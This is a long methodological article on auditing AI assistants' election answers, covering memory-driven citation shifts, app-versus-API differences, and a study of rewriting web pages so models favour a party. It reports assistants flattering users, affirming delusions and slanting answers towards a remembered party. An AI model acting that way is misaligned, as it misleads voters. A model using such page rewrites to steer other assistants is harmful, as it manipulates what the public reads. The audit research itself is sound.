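- The user likes to read a named publisher, which was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- The user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms.
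- The user keeps a houseplant on their desk.

The houseplant memory was a placebo, used to test whether having any memory, regardless of its content, changed the citations. On average, it had no detectable effect on them.

Hagar tested three OpenAI and three Anthropic models on five questions about the midterms, ten times in each condition, for a total of 3,000 answers. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, so the memory could change which articles the model cited but not which ones the search found. Three articles each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory.

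Naming a preferred publisher in the memory had the largest effect. It raised that publisher's presence among the first three citations by 33 percentage points if it was left-leaning or centrist and by 39 if it was right-leaning. The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles, so the preferred publisher mostly moved up the list. The GPT models cited only about three, so the memory often added a publisher that would otherwise have been missing. With GPT-6 Luna, the right-leaning publisher's presence rose from 8% to 58%.

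For the party memories, Hagar calculated the partisan balance of the first three citations:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles cited, up to three

An answer that cites two left-leaning articles and one centrist article scores −2/3. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one raises the score to 0. The Republican memory raised the average by 0.125, about as much as making that replacement in one answer in five.

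The Democratic memory moved the balance left by only 0.035, which was not statistically significant. Compared with the houseplant memory, the shift was about 0.05 and distinguishable from zero, so there may be a small effect. Hagar suggests that the citations already leaned left without any memory, so they had less room to move further. That can explain only part of the asymmetry, because the models' starting scores were between −0.10 and −0.36, and an answer that cited only left-leaning articles would have scored −1.

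Neither occupation had a significant effect, so there is no good evidence that the models guessed a user's party from their job and acted on it. The distrust memory shifted citations rightward about as much as the Republican one. It also increased citations of the misleading articles by 6.3 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing them in 24% of answers to 54%, while the OpenAI models never cited them. However, this memory also said that the user was working on a theory about the election, so a model might have cited such an article because it seemed relevant to that work.

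TRACE tests an open research harness, and the effects could be larger or smaller in ChatGPT or Claude. A commercial product might store dozens of notes about a user, most of them unrelated to politics, while the models in Hagar's experiment received one short memory immediately before the question. The experiment also measured sources and included no questions about who was running, so it can't show whether a remembered party changes which candidates an answer names.

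### The Princeton field audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project tested memory in the commercial product, using the accounts of its 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, the project's browser extension submitted questions on Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. It submitted each question four times per account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

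Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer's slant from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Each model received all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory. An answer that mentioned the user's job or family could still have revealed that it had used memory.

#### The new subtraction

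Call the scores with memory on P₁ and P₂, and those with it off T₁ and T₂. The researchers measured the extra slant as:

extra slant = average of |Pᵢ − Tⱼ| over the four on–off pairs − |T₁ − T₂|

Suppose a participant's answers score 1 and 1 with memory on, and −1 and 0 with it off. Comparing each memory-on answer with each memory-off answer gives gaps of 2, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Subtracting the difference of 1 between the two memory-off answers leaves an extra slant of 0.5. One participant's result is mostly noise, but the average across many participants and questions is informative.

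The second memory-off answer replaces the duplicate account as the control. Because it comes from the same person's account, nothing about the person differs between the conditions.

Subtracting only the gap between the two memory-off answers can still hide a real effect, as subtracting the noise floor did with pairs of puppets. Subtracting the average of the on–on and off–off gaps solves this. (The project's diagram may mean this version, because it describes the subtracted part as the gap between answers in the same setting.) If an assistant names Adams first at rate p with memory off and q with it on, the result is:

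on–off gap − average same-setting gap = (q − p)²

This is zero only when the two rates are equal. But it shrinks the effect, since a change of 20 points becomes 4, and it doesn't show the direction. For that, an auditor needs the averages:

shift towards own party = s × [(P₁ + P₂)/2 − (T₁ + T₂)/2]

Here s is 1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat. In the example, the shift is 1.5 points for a Republican participant and −1.5 points for a Democrat.

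#### What memory changed

The extra slant was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and was very unlikely to be due to chance. Answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.05). The effect on slant was largest for questions about the news. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls these results preliminary and says the numbers may change.

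An average change of 0.1 points could mean that nearly every answer moved slightly, or that one in 30 moved by three points. In one example of a large change that the project published, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of the 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen about one time in four even if memory had no effect. In the same week, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates. The findings needn't conflict, because the chatbots in the NPR test that Bot Mutiny described listed candidates only after follow-up prompts.

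The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in sources or tone and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasise. It also found that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. TRACE's large effects on sources are compatible with this, because few people's memories are likely to name a favourite publisher, and the effect was much smaller when the memories Hagar tested named only a party.

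The researchers also recorded which candidate each answer named first, which is a much more direct measure of political visibility than slant.

### Real users, scripted puppets and AI agents

An auditor who studies real users can't choose what the assistant remembers about them. The Princeton design can measure the combined effect of everything in a participant's memory, but can't show whether the cause was a remark about abortion, a job or a home town. An auditor using sock puppets can test each of these separately. AI agents, which are puppets controlled by a language model instead of a fixed script, fall somewhere between real users and scripted puppets.

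| | Scripted puppets | AI agents | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The auditor writes every message | The auditor writes the persona, and a model chooses what to do | The auditor chooses the questions and turns memory on or off |
| Realism | Lowest, because behaviour is predictable | Higher, but still an imitation | Highest, for the people who agree to take part |
| Privacy | No real person's history | No real person's history | Answers may reveal health, work or family details |
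| Cost | Usually lowest | Model use and account upkeep | Recruitment, payment and consent |

Privacy is a bigger problem here than in search audits. Among the 577 users in Garimella's sample with at least three memories, 83% had a medium risk of being re-identified from the combined details. About 6% of all memories identified somebody else, such as a child or a colleague, who had never agreed to take part. The Princeton participants could read every answer and hide any part before sharing it, and software then removed sensitive information. These precautions were sensible, but they can also remove evidence. If a participant hides the sentence that mentions a sick parent, the researchers may lose the clearest sign that memory affected the answer.

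A field audit of real users can show that memory changes the answers, and puppets with different inserted memories can then help auditors find out which kinds of information are responsible.

#### Agents with a fixed persona

In the largest trial of AI agents as sock puppets, Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X from November 5 to 28, 2024 (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a Pew classification of American political types, with 80 accounts for each persona. A GPT-4o agent read each post in its feed and decided, as that persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

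Real people's age, location and behaviour vary together, so it's hard to know which of them a platform is responding to. Morosini and colleagues kept the persona fixed and changed only what X could see. Of each persona's 80 accounts, 20 were controls, 20 had a different location, 20 a different age and 20 a name suggesting a different gender. For a persona π, the effect of changing a visible signal from s₀ to s₁ is:

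Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

E[Y] is the average outcome, such as the share of political posts in the feed. If an agent playing a 25-year-old progressive states its age to X as 55, it still reacts to each post as a 25-year-old progressive would, so a difference in the feed comes from how X responds to the stated age.

X's algorithmic feed showed more right-leaning posts than its chronological feed, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. Age, gender and location made little difference on average. Within individual personas, however, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would predict. These effects went in different directions, so reporting only the average would have hidden them.

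The same method could test an assistant. An agent could play a voter who asks for help with recipes, work and family problems for several weeks and then asks about the Senate race. The agent would create a more natural history than a script, and the auditor would have a complete record of it. But the assistant's replies would affect what the agent wrote next, so the histories of two agents with the same persona would gradually diverge, and each condition would need many agents.

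Agents may also reveal less about themselves than people do. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found weaker signs of stable individual preferences among agents than among human users. If the same is true of agents that chat with an assistant, the assistant would have less information to use for personalisation, and the audit would underestimate how much personalisation real users experience.

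Agents can also do other parts of an audit. For *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand built an agent that works through companies' data-request forms, collects evidence and looks for manipulative design. A similar agent might help an election auditor operate consumer apps whose menus keep changing.

### Unequal treatment or good service

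Suppose an assistant's memory of one voter mentions a disabled parent, and its memory of another mentions a small business. Both voters ask about the race between Adams and Baker. Most of the first answer is about Baker's plan for home care, and most of the second is about Adams's tax cuts. Whether measured by mentions or words, the two voters have received unequal answers about the candidates.

Giving two voters different answers can be defended as good service because each gets the information most useful to them. A well-informed friend would do the same, and identical answers might serve both voters badly. OpenAI presents memory as a way to start conversations from shared context, so that users don't have to explain their circumstances every time. It would also be odd to accept a voting-advice website that matches parties to a voter's views but object when an assistant does something similar.

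People who use a voting-advice website have asked for a match and can see the answers they gave, while people who ask an assistant about an election may not know that an old conversation has affected the reply. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT users can view and correct a summary of their memories, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that users can't see everything ChatGPT remembers about them.

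Tailoring can also reinforce what people already believe. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) warns that people may end up "insulated from the truth by the very tools they use to seek it". Unequal treatment is also hard to object to when users can't see it. Timoneda points out that a user who gets a refusal can't know that someone else got an answer. Neither OpenAI's published rules for its models nor Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness specified how a model should treat a user whose politics it had inferred.

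Much of the disagreement depends on whether the remembered fact is relevant to the question. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, treats needless use of a memory as a fault called over-personalisation. In one example, the assistant remembers that the user loves programming, and the user asks about the most important issues in today's political climate. An answer about technology policy would be tailored to the user but wouldn't answer the question well.

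A priority that the voter states in the question is clearly relevant, but it can't explain the Princeton results. The project's sample voting-advice question already included a priority ("I care most about my cost of living"), and participants sent the same wording with memory on and off. Any shift therefore came from something the voter hadn't mentioned in the question. It might have been useful information, such as a memory that the voter rents their home, or a guess about their party.

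An auditor can separate these possibilities by giving two groups of puppets the same stated priority and the same memories about housing and work, but making one group Republican and the other Democratic. If Baker's mention share then differs between the groups, the remembered party caused the difference. That difference would be hard to defend as good service, because both groups asked for the same information about the same race.

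Leaving candidates out is harder to defend than changing the emphasis. A voter who reads mostly about Baker's home-care plan can still ask about Adams. But if a memory leads the assistant to omit Cole when the voter asks who is running, the voter may never learn that Cole is a candidate.

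## Consumer apps, developer interfaces and retrieved sources

Timoneda's scripted voters reached the commercial models through APIs, and Hagar's experiment ran inside an open research harness. Real voters mostly use apps. Search auditors used the ordinary search page instead of an API because they relied on a puppet seeing what the public sees. Auditors of assistants often give up this premise and use APIs because they are cheaper and easier to control. Damião and colleagues mixed answers from apps and APIs.

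That is a problem because an app and its API can give different answers. An app adds a system prompt, filters, memory and a search tool to the model, and an API request may lack any of these. The company may also run a different version of the model in each. The best comparisons so far didn't use election questions, but they show how much the answers can differ.

### The same prompts sent both ways

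Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison, in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using both the web app and the closest matching API model for each. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and covered topics including arithmetic, general knowledge, social bias and flattery of the user.

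The researchers tried to keep everything the same except whether a question went through an app or an API. They turned off memory and chat history, opened a new browser and a new chat for every question, and sent everything from one network. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where this wasn't possible and they instead told it in the prompt not to search. Their software held back each question until every app and API session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. They did this five times per question.

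API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than app answers (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6), and all seven systems did worse in the app. The apps were also less consistent. Two API answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for two app answers, so app answers disagreed about two thirds more often (5.2% against 3.1%). An auditor who ran a pilot on the API could therefore plan too few repeats for the app.

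The accuracy gap was much larger on one benchmark than on the rest. It uses quarrels posted on Reddit, describing each side in a separate chat to check whether the model tells both people they are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on it in the app. Without this benchmark, the simple average of the gaps falls from about 3.5 points to 2.4. The result is still relevant to election audits, because a model that sides with whoever is asking may also side with voters who reveal a preference.

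On some benchmarks, models scored higher in the app than through the API, which can change how systems rank. On the social bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the app but hardly changed the accuracy gap. The average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and similar settings had no detectable effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one case. The circulated prompts may have been out of date, or the company may have been running a different model under the same name, but an outsider can't tell which.

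An election auditor cannot apply the 3.4 points as a correction. The gap in candidates' visibility may well be larger, because Wang and colleagues removed web search from both the app and the API and mostly used questions with one right answer. "Who is running for Senate?" has many acceptable answers, and an app and an API may search for them differently.

#### Gaps in both directions

In an earlier study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 14 scenarios in both the ChatGPT app and the API. A separate language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions. Research assistants pasted each message into the app by hand. They then graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

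GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation presented both API models as a way to evaluate the ones in ChatGPT, so researchers had good reason to expect the API and app to behave similarly.

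The API also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5's API endpoint, the address from which a company serves a model, showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in the benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues used as the basis for their method. When they tested the same endpoint in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the testing procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. Each condition had only 14 conversations, so the ratios are rough, but such a large change is hard to attribute to chance. Anyone who had tested the app in August and the API in October would have mistaken this change for a difference between the app and the API.

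*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports on 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, in which the apps were generally more flattering than the APIs. But when DeepSeek was given both sides of a quarrel, it told both people they were in the right 43% of the time in the app and 82.3% of the time through the API. An auditor therefore can't assume that the gap between app and API for one product will have the same size, or even the same direction, for another.

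#### Correcting API results with a small app sample

An auditor might hope to collect most answers cheaply through the API and use a small app sample to correct them. Suppose the auditor sends 2,000 questions to the API alone and another 200 to both the API and the app, and records whether each answer names Adams first. The corrected estimate is the API rate on the 2,000 questions plus the difference between the app and API rates on the 200. If p is the rate at which answers name Adams first, r is the correlation between app and API answers to the same question, n is 200 and N is 2,000, then:

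margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × [2(1 − r)/n + 1/N])

With p near 50% and r at 0.3, the margin is about 8.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 app answers alone. The correction adds more noise than the API data remove unless r is above about 0.55, which is unlikely for single answers because assistants' answers vary so much. The API is more useful for trying out questions and for experiments that need control over the model's input.

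### The dispute over Claude's voting answers

The difference between apps and APIs became the subject of a public dispute just before the 2026 midterms. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a consulting firm, Dewey Square Group, to put voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. According to Bot Mutiny's account of NPR's story, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

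Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

Both sides could be right. On Claude.ai, questions about registration or polling places bring up a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting resource, according to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes these banners as an addition to the generated text. A comparison of the text alone would miss the banner, even though a voter who first read the wrong deadline in the text might well find the right one by following the banner.

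"Comparable" should also be quantified. If the comparison had used 100 answers from each source, and a third of each set had been wrong, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, too wide to rule out a considerable improvement in the app. IFPG could settle this by publishing the paired answers and screenshots showing any banner.

Meta made the same objection in 2024 to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, which had tested election questions through APIs. A Meta spokesperson said the analysis was "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public used Meta AI. When Meta sent the same prompts to Meta AI, most of the answers directed users to state election authorities.

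The objection is fair, because API tests show only how the API behaves, and a headline about what "Claude" or "Meta AI" tells voters needs evidence from the consumer app. But a company that dismisses API tests should also let outsiders test the app, since otherwise nobody outside the company can check its claims.

The system prompt could affect candidates' visibility much more than a banner about registration deadlines does. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. An API audit that week could have missed the change, because an auditor's API requests don't normally include those instructions.

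### Limits on testing the app

Apps limit how many questions an account can send. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries in any three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit. At that pace, the 720 answers needed to detect a 60–40 split with ten answers per question would take more than 14 hours, and the roughly 3,170 needed to support a claim of equality would take more than 63 hours. An auditor therefore has to spread the collection over several waves.

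Terms of service are a bigger obstacle. They may forbid automated use of the app even for research, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and a company that enforces them can close the auditor's accounts. The 2020 US ruling on discrimination audits concerned criminal liability under one hacking law and doesn't oblige a company to keep serving a researcher. An auditor should read each product's terms, get legal and ethical review before collecting data, and publish which rules applied.

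A company may limit how many accounts one person can open or require accurate personal details, and either rule makes it harder to run many sock puppets. Wang and colleagues used paid accounts (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro) and note that other subscription tiers may behave differently. Voters on free plans may have a different model or a weaker search tool, so an audit of paid accounts can miss what much of the public sees.

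Kirgis and colleagues avoided automated browsing by copying text by hand, but their 28 app conversations took 560 turns. Volunteers can also ask the questions from their own accounts, as in the Princeton field audit, or the company can give the auditor permission. An auditor who has permission shouldn't show the company the questions in advance, because it could adjust the assistant's answers to them.

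Some researchers have approximated the app instead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that OpenAI doesn't make ChatGPT's web responses available through an API. To estimate what the app would refuse, the researchers combined results from OpenAI's moderation service with responses from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. This is a sensible way to monitor many topics cheaply, but Wang and colleagues failed to reproduce the apps, so such an approximation isn't trustworthy until someone has checked it against the app itself.

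#### What EU law offers researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. In April 2024 the Commission published guidelines that named generative AI as one source of such risks. Article 40 requires the services to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data, and to give vetted researchers access to some other data.

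It is less clear which assistants this covers. Stanusch and colleagues give Copilot in Bing as an example of a very large search engine with a built-in language model. But they note that the DSA was written for services that carry users' content, while a chatbot generates its own. The EU's AI Act covers language models, but in their reading it doesn't address content moderation or risks to the quality of information. They also found that companies rarely offered researchers API access for this kind of testing.

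Even where Article 40 applies, an answer in a private chat is probably not publicly accessible data, so an auditor might need the vetting procedure to see what real voters received. It is also unclear whether the article gives researchers any right to send automated questions to an app. Data that a company selects can differ from what appears on the screen. Wang and colleagues warn of this, citing an audit of the research interfaces that Meta and TikTok provide under the article.

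Companies hold some of the most useful evidence. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of 250,000 conversations from one week concerned elections or voting. Users more often asked for information to help them reach their own conclusions, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, than for a recommendation. Outside auditors cannot check the 0.51% figure or see how prominent each candidate was in the answers. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to provide programmatic access that reproduces the chat product as closely as possible. An election audit would also need the retrieved pages.

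### Freezing the retrieved pages

Suppose an auditor tests the app itself with neutral questions, and Adams gets 60% of the mentions and Baker 40%. The assistant may have retrieved pages that were mostly about Adams, or the model may have favoured Adams when summarising balanced pages.

An auditor can separate these explanations by using saved pages, as in the Columbus and Cleveland example and Hagar's TRACE experiments. With web search off and the pages fixed, the auditor changes one thing at a time, such as the text of one page or the description of the voter. Any difference in the answers that remains after enough repeats must come from that change.

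One useful test is to swap the candidates' names throughout the pages. If the model treats the names alike, Adams's share should fall from 60% to 40%. Suppose it falls only to 50%. If the pages add P points to Adams's share and the model's own treatment of the name adds N, then:

50 + P + N = 60

50 − P + N = 50

Both P and N are 5, so half of Adams's ten-point advantage over an equal share comes from the pages and half from the model. This assumes the two effects add up. Swapping the pages also works better for little-known candidates, because a model that recognises the incumbent may detect that the swapped pages are wrong.

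Freezing the pages doesn't explain why the assistant retrieved them. If the model searched for "Adams Senate race" when the voter had asked who was running, the model caused some of the imbalance in the pages. The auditor should save the search query whenever the product displays it, then run a neutral query and compare the results. Because auditors usually give the frozen pages to an API model, the result may not hold exactly for the app.

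### VoteGEO-Bench

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or rewriting web pages so that AI assistants will use them in their answers, much as websites try to rank higher in search results. Campaigns and political influence operations were already doing this before the 2026 midterms, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the NPR story. Bot Mutiny has also covered reporting on sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates for the House.

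Zhang and Xiao (2026) used frozen pages in *VoteGEO-Bench* to measure how much a party could gain from this. They reused the questions from Cen and colleagues' study of the 2024 US campaign and Miyazaki and Hall's study of the 2026 Japanese election, and recovered the text of 17,251 web pages that Google or the Japanese study's models had returned at the time.

#### Where the citations went

Zhang and Xiao sorted the sources by how easily a candidate or party could publish or change them. The table compares citations from four models in the Japanese data with Google's results in the American data. The American figure for the press comes from subtraction.

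| Kind of source | Models, Japan 2026 | Google, US 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned or self-published, such as party websites | 24.8–44.3% | 5.1% |
| Open platforms, such as Reddit | up to 22.2% | 4.5% |
| Press, earned or paid | 46.4–60.9% | about 51% |
| Independent institutions, such as government agencies | 1.4–3.0% | 39.3% |

The models drew heavily on sources that parties control, but the two columns differ in country, year and type of question as well as in technology. The Japanese questions asked which party to support, so party websites were natural sources. Major Japanese newspapers also block AI systems. An auditor would have to send the same questions to a search engine and an assistant on the same day to learn whether assistants rely more on party websites.

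IFPG's researchers found that the type of question affected the sources too. When they asked about opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sites. When they asked who was winning a race, all the products commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket.

Zhang and Xiao also measured what percentage of the pages used over a set of days appeared on every one of those days. In the Japanese data, this ranged from 2.7% for questions about constitutional amendment to 8.8% for questions about social insurance. In seven days spread over the American campaign, it was 12.5% for questions about candidates' backgrounds and zero for recent news. The measure is strict, since a page that appears on six days out of seven is treated the same as one that appears on only one. Still, pages saved on Monday may represent Friday's answers poorly, so an auditor should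 save pages in every wave.

#### Rewriting one page

For each question, Zhang and Xiao picked a party and one page that mentioned it, had a language model rewrite that page, and left all the others unchanged. They gave the pages to GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search off. The exposure gain for question i is:

Δᵢ = φ(tᵢ, ȳᵢ) − φ(tᵢ, yᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the party, yᵢ is the answer with the original page, ȳᵢ is the answer with the rewritten page, and φ is a measure of the party's exposure. One measure was whether the answer named the party. Another was share of voice, which divides the words of each sentence equally among the parties it mentions. If a 12-word sentence mentions two parties and an 8-word sentence mentions only the second, the first party gets 6 of the 20 words, or 30%. If the rewritten page raises that to 36%, Δ is 6 percentage points. None of the measures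 accounts for tone.

The researchers also generated answers again without any rewriting. These placebo answers do the job of a duplicate control.

The researchers tested 11 ways of rewriting a page, in four groups. Structural changes gave the page clearer sections or a layout designed for language models. Argumentative changes stressed what set the party apart from its rivals, or raised opposing arguments and rebutted them. The third group added evidence, such as quotations and statistics, and the fourth changed only the style. For rewrites by a model that was told which party to promote, the table shows the average gain, in percentage points, in the share of answers naming that party.

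| | US Democrats | Japan, four largest parties | Japan, three smallest parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named before rewriting | 85.9% | 72.4% | 28.6% |
| Structure | +0.8 | +4.3 | +4.1 |
| Argument | +0.5 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Evidence | +0.4 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Style | +0.1 | +1.3 | +0.2 |

Structural changes worked most reliably, with statistically significant gains for all three models on all three of the study's measures. Changes to argument were the next most reliable, and changes to style rarely had a detectable effect. For the smallest parties, a 4.1-point gain from reorganising one page is large, because it raises their chance of being named by about a seventh.

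The rewriting seldom worked unless the model was told which party to promote. Naming the party raised the number of significant gains from one to 24, out of 36 combinations of rewriting group, model and measure. Election pages usually discuss several parties (92% of the American ones mentioned both Democrats and Republicans), so making a page clearer or more forceful may help an opponent. Of the failed attempts examined that tried to sharpen comparisons in the Japanese pages, about a quarter had strengthened an opponent and another quarter had deleted the name of the party they were meant to help.

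A real campaign could be more or less effective than in this experiment. It could rewrite dozens of pages instead of one, but an assistant might never retrieve them, and opponents could rewrite pages too. The experiment assumes the model has already received the page, so it doesn't account for competition to appear in the search results.

#### The same pages for different voters

Zhang and Xiao also kept the pages the same and changed only the description of the voter. With GPT-4o mini, the Democrats' share of voice was 61.1% when the prompt described the voter as a Democrat and 49.5% when it described a Republican, a gap of 11.6 points. Because the pages were the same, the model must have caused this gap. Sharpening the comparison on a single page raised the Democrats' share for the Democratic voter by only about 2 points.

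The gap was much smaller for the two newer models, at 3.4 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap also depended on the party label. When the researchers instead described voters by religiosity, interest in politics and what they looked for in a candidate, GPT-4o mini gave the Democrats 56.9% for both the left-leaning and right-leaning profiles. All three models are older and smaller than those in today's leading apps, so the figures are better evidence for the method than for what voters now see.

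### Who is responsible when the sources are uneven

Suppose Baker's campaign publishes a clear page on every issue, Adams's campaign publishes very little, and the local newspapers block AI systems. An assistant finds Baker's pages, summarises them accurately, and gives Baker 65% of the mentions. When auditors repeat the test using saved copies of the pages with the candidates' names swapped, Adams gets the advantage, so the model itself is not biased towards either candidate.

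The disparity would shrink if Adams's campaign wrote better pages, if the newspapers opened their archives, or if the assistant relied less on campaign websites. Researchers can run an experiment to estimate how much each of these causes contributes, but the results won't determine who ought to change.

Baker's campaign did nothing wrong by explaining its policies clearly. Publishing the same material on a site posing as a local newspaper would have been wrong, because readers and assistants would have treated advertising as reporting. The newspapers are entitled to protect their work, but when they block assistants from using it, more of the answer comes from the parties.

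The company behind the assistant can truthfully say that the model only summarised the web, but this is a weak excuse because the company decides how the assistant searches, how many sources it reads and how much weight a campaign's own site gets. It can also add sources, as OpenAI did with Democracy Works' voting information. The voter doesn't choose the sources and sees only the finished answer. An auditor should therefore attribute the disparity to the assistant and explain that it came from the sources.

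The company's duty to correct uneven coverage is clearest when an answer to "Who is running?" leaves out a candidate, whatever the campaigns have published. To even out the coverage of Adams and Baker, the company would have to choose a baseline, and it might reasonably prefer to tell the voter that most of the answer came from Baker's own website.

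## An audit of one Senate race worked through

Suppose Adams, the incumbent, is running for a US Senate seat against Baker, the main challenger, and Cole, an independent. An auditor wants to test three hypotheses about one assistant: that it names each candidate first equally often, that these rates don't depend on where the voter lives, and that they don't depend on a stored note about the voter's party. The race is invented, and all figures for the audit's design and results are illustrative.

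### The query budget

The auditor writes 40 neutral questions, based on what voters in the state have searched for. None of them names a candidate or asks about local events, and everyone in the state has the same Senate ballot, so the right answers are the same everywhere. Sock puppets ask the questions from a city, a suburb, a small town and a rural county. There are three waves, at nine weeks, five weeks and one week before the election. In each wave and place, every question gets five repeats with memory off and five with memory on:

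40 questions × 4 places × 3 waves × 5 repeats × 2 memory settings = 4,800 answers

That total is for one assistant. Wang and colleagues set themselves a limit of 150 queries every three hours, and at that rate the 1,600 answers in each wave take 32 hours, so the news changes between the first questions and the last. In their study, the hour of the day explained at most 0.11% of the variation in whether answers were correct, but no news story could have changed the right answers to their benchmark questions.

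Testing memory in the city only reduces a wave to 1,000 answers and 20 hours, which leaves time for two of the two-hour stops a rate limit would require. The table compares the two designs and lists the detectable differences in how often the assistant names Adams first.

| Illustrative budget | Memory tested in all places | Memory tested in the city only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per wave | 1,600 | 1,000 |
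| Hours per wave | 32 | 20 |
| Answers in three waves | 4,800 | 3,000 |
| Detectable difference between two places | 6 points | 8 points |
| Detectable effect of memory | 4 points | 8 points |
| Detectable difference in memory's effect between two places | 11 points | Not testable |

The smaller design can't detect an interaction between memory and place. If the note about the voter's party raised Adams's rate by 15 points in the city and not at all in the county, the auditor would see only the 15-point increase and couldn't say whether it applied elsewhere. The loss is smaller than it looks, because even the full design would probably miss an interaction of less than 11 points.

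### Running a wave

The auditor opens 25 accounts, five with memory off in each of the four places and five more with memory on in the city. Each account asks every question once per wave, so the five repeats come from five different accounts. Every six minutes, five accounts send the same question at the same moment, one from each place plus one with memory on. A wave consists of 200 such rounds and a location check on each account; the checks add half an hour in total. A computer shuffles the rounds and records the random seed, as Hagar did, so that others can reproduce the order.

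If one of the five queries fails, the software repeats the whole round, because otherwise the county's average might rest on different questions from the city's. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran into this problem when they tested whether five language models judge job, loan and medical cases differently according to the person's name. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores relative to white applicants' by 0.32 points when the two groups had different applications, but the effect shrank to 0.01 on shared applications.

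### What the budget can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a fixed set of questions can reliably detect. For two places with equal numbers of answers, it becomes:

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + 2σ²/K) / n]

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers per question in each place. The variance of answers to the same question is σ², which is at most 0.25 for a yes-or-no measure. The standard deviation of the location effect across questions is ω. The 2.8 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power.

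Over three waves, each place has 600 answers with memory off, or 15 per question. If location affects every question equally (ω = 0), the smallest difference the auditor can detect is about 8 points. In a single wave, with 200 answers per place, it is about 14 points.

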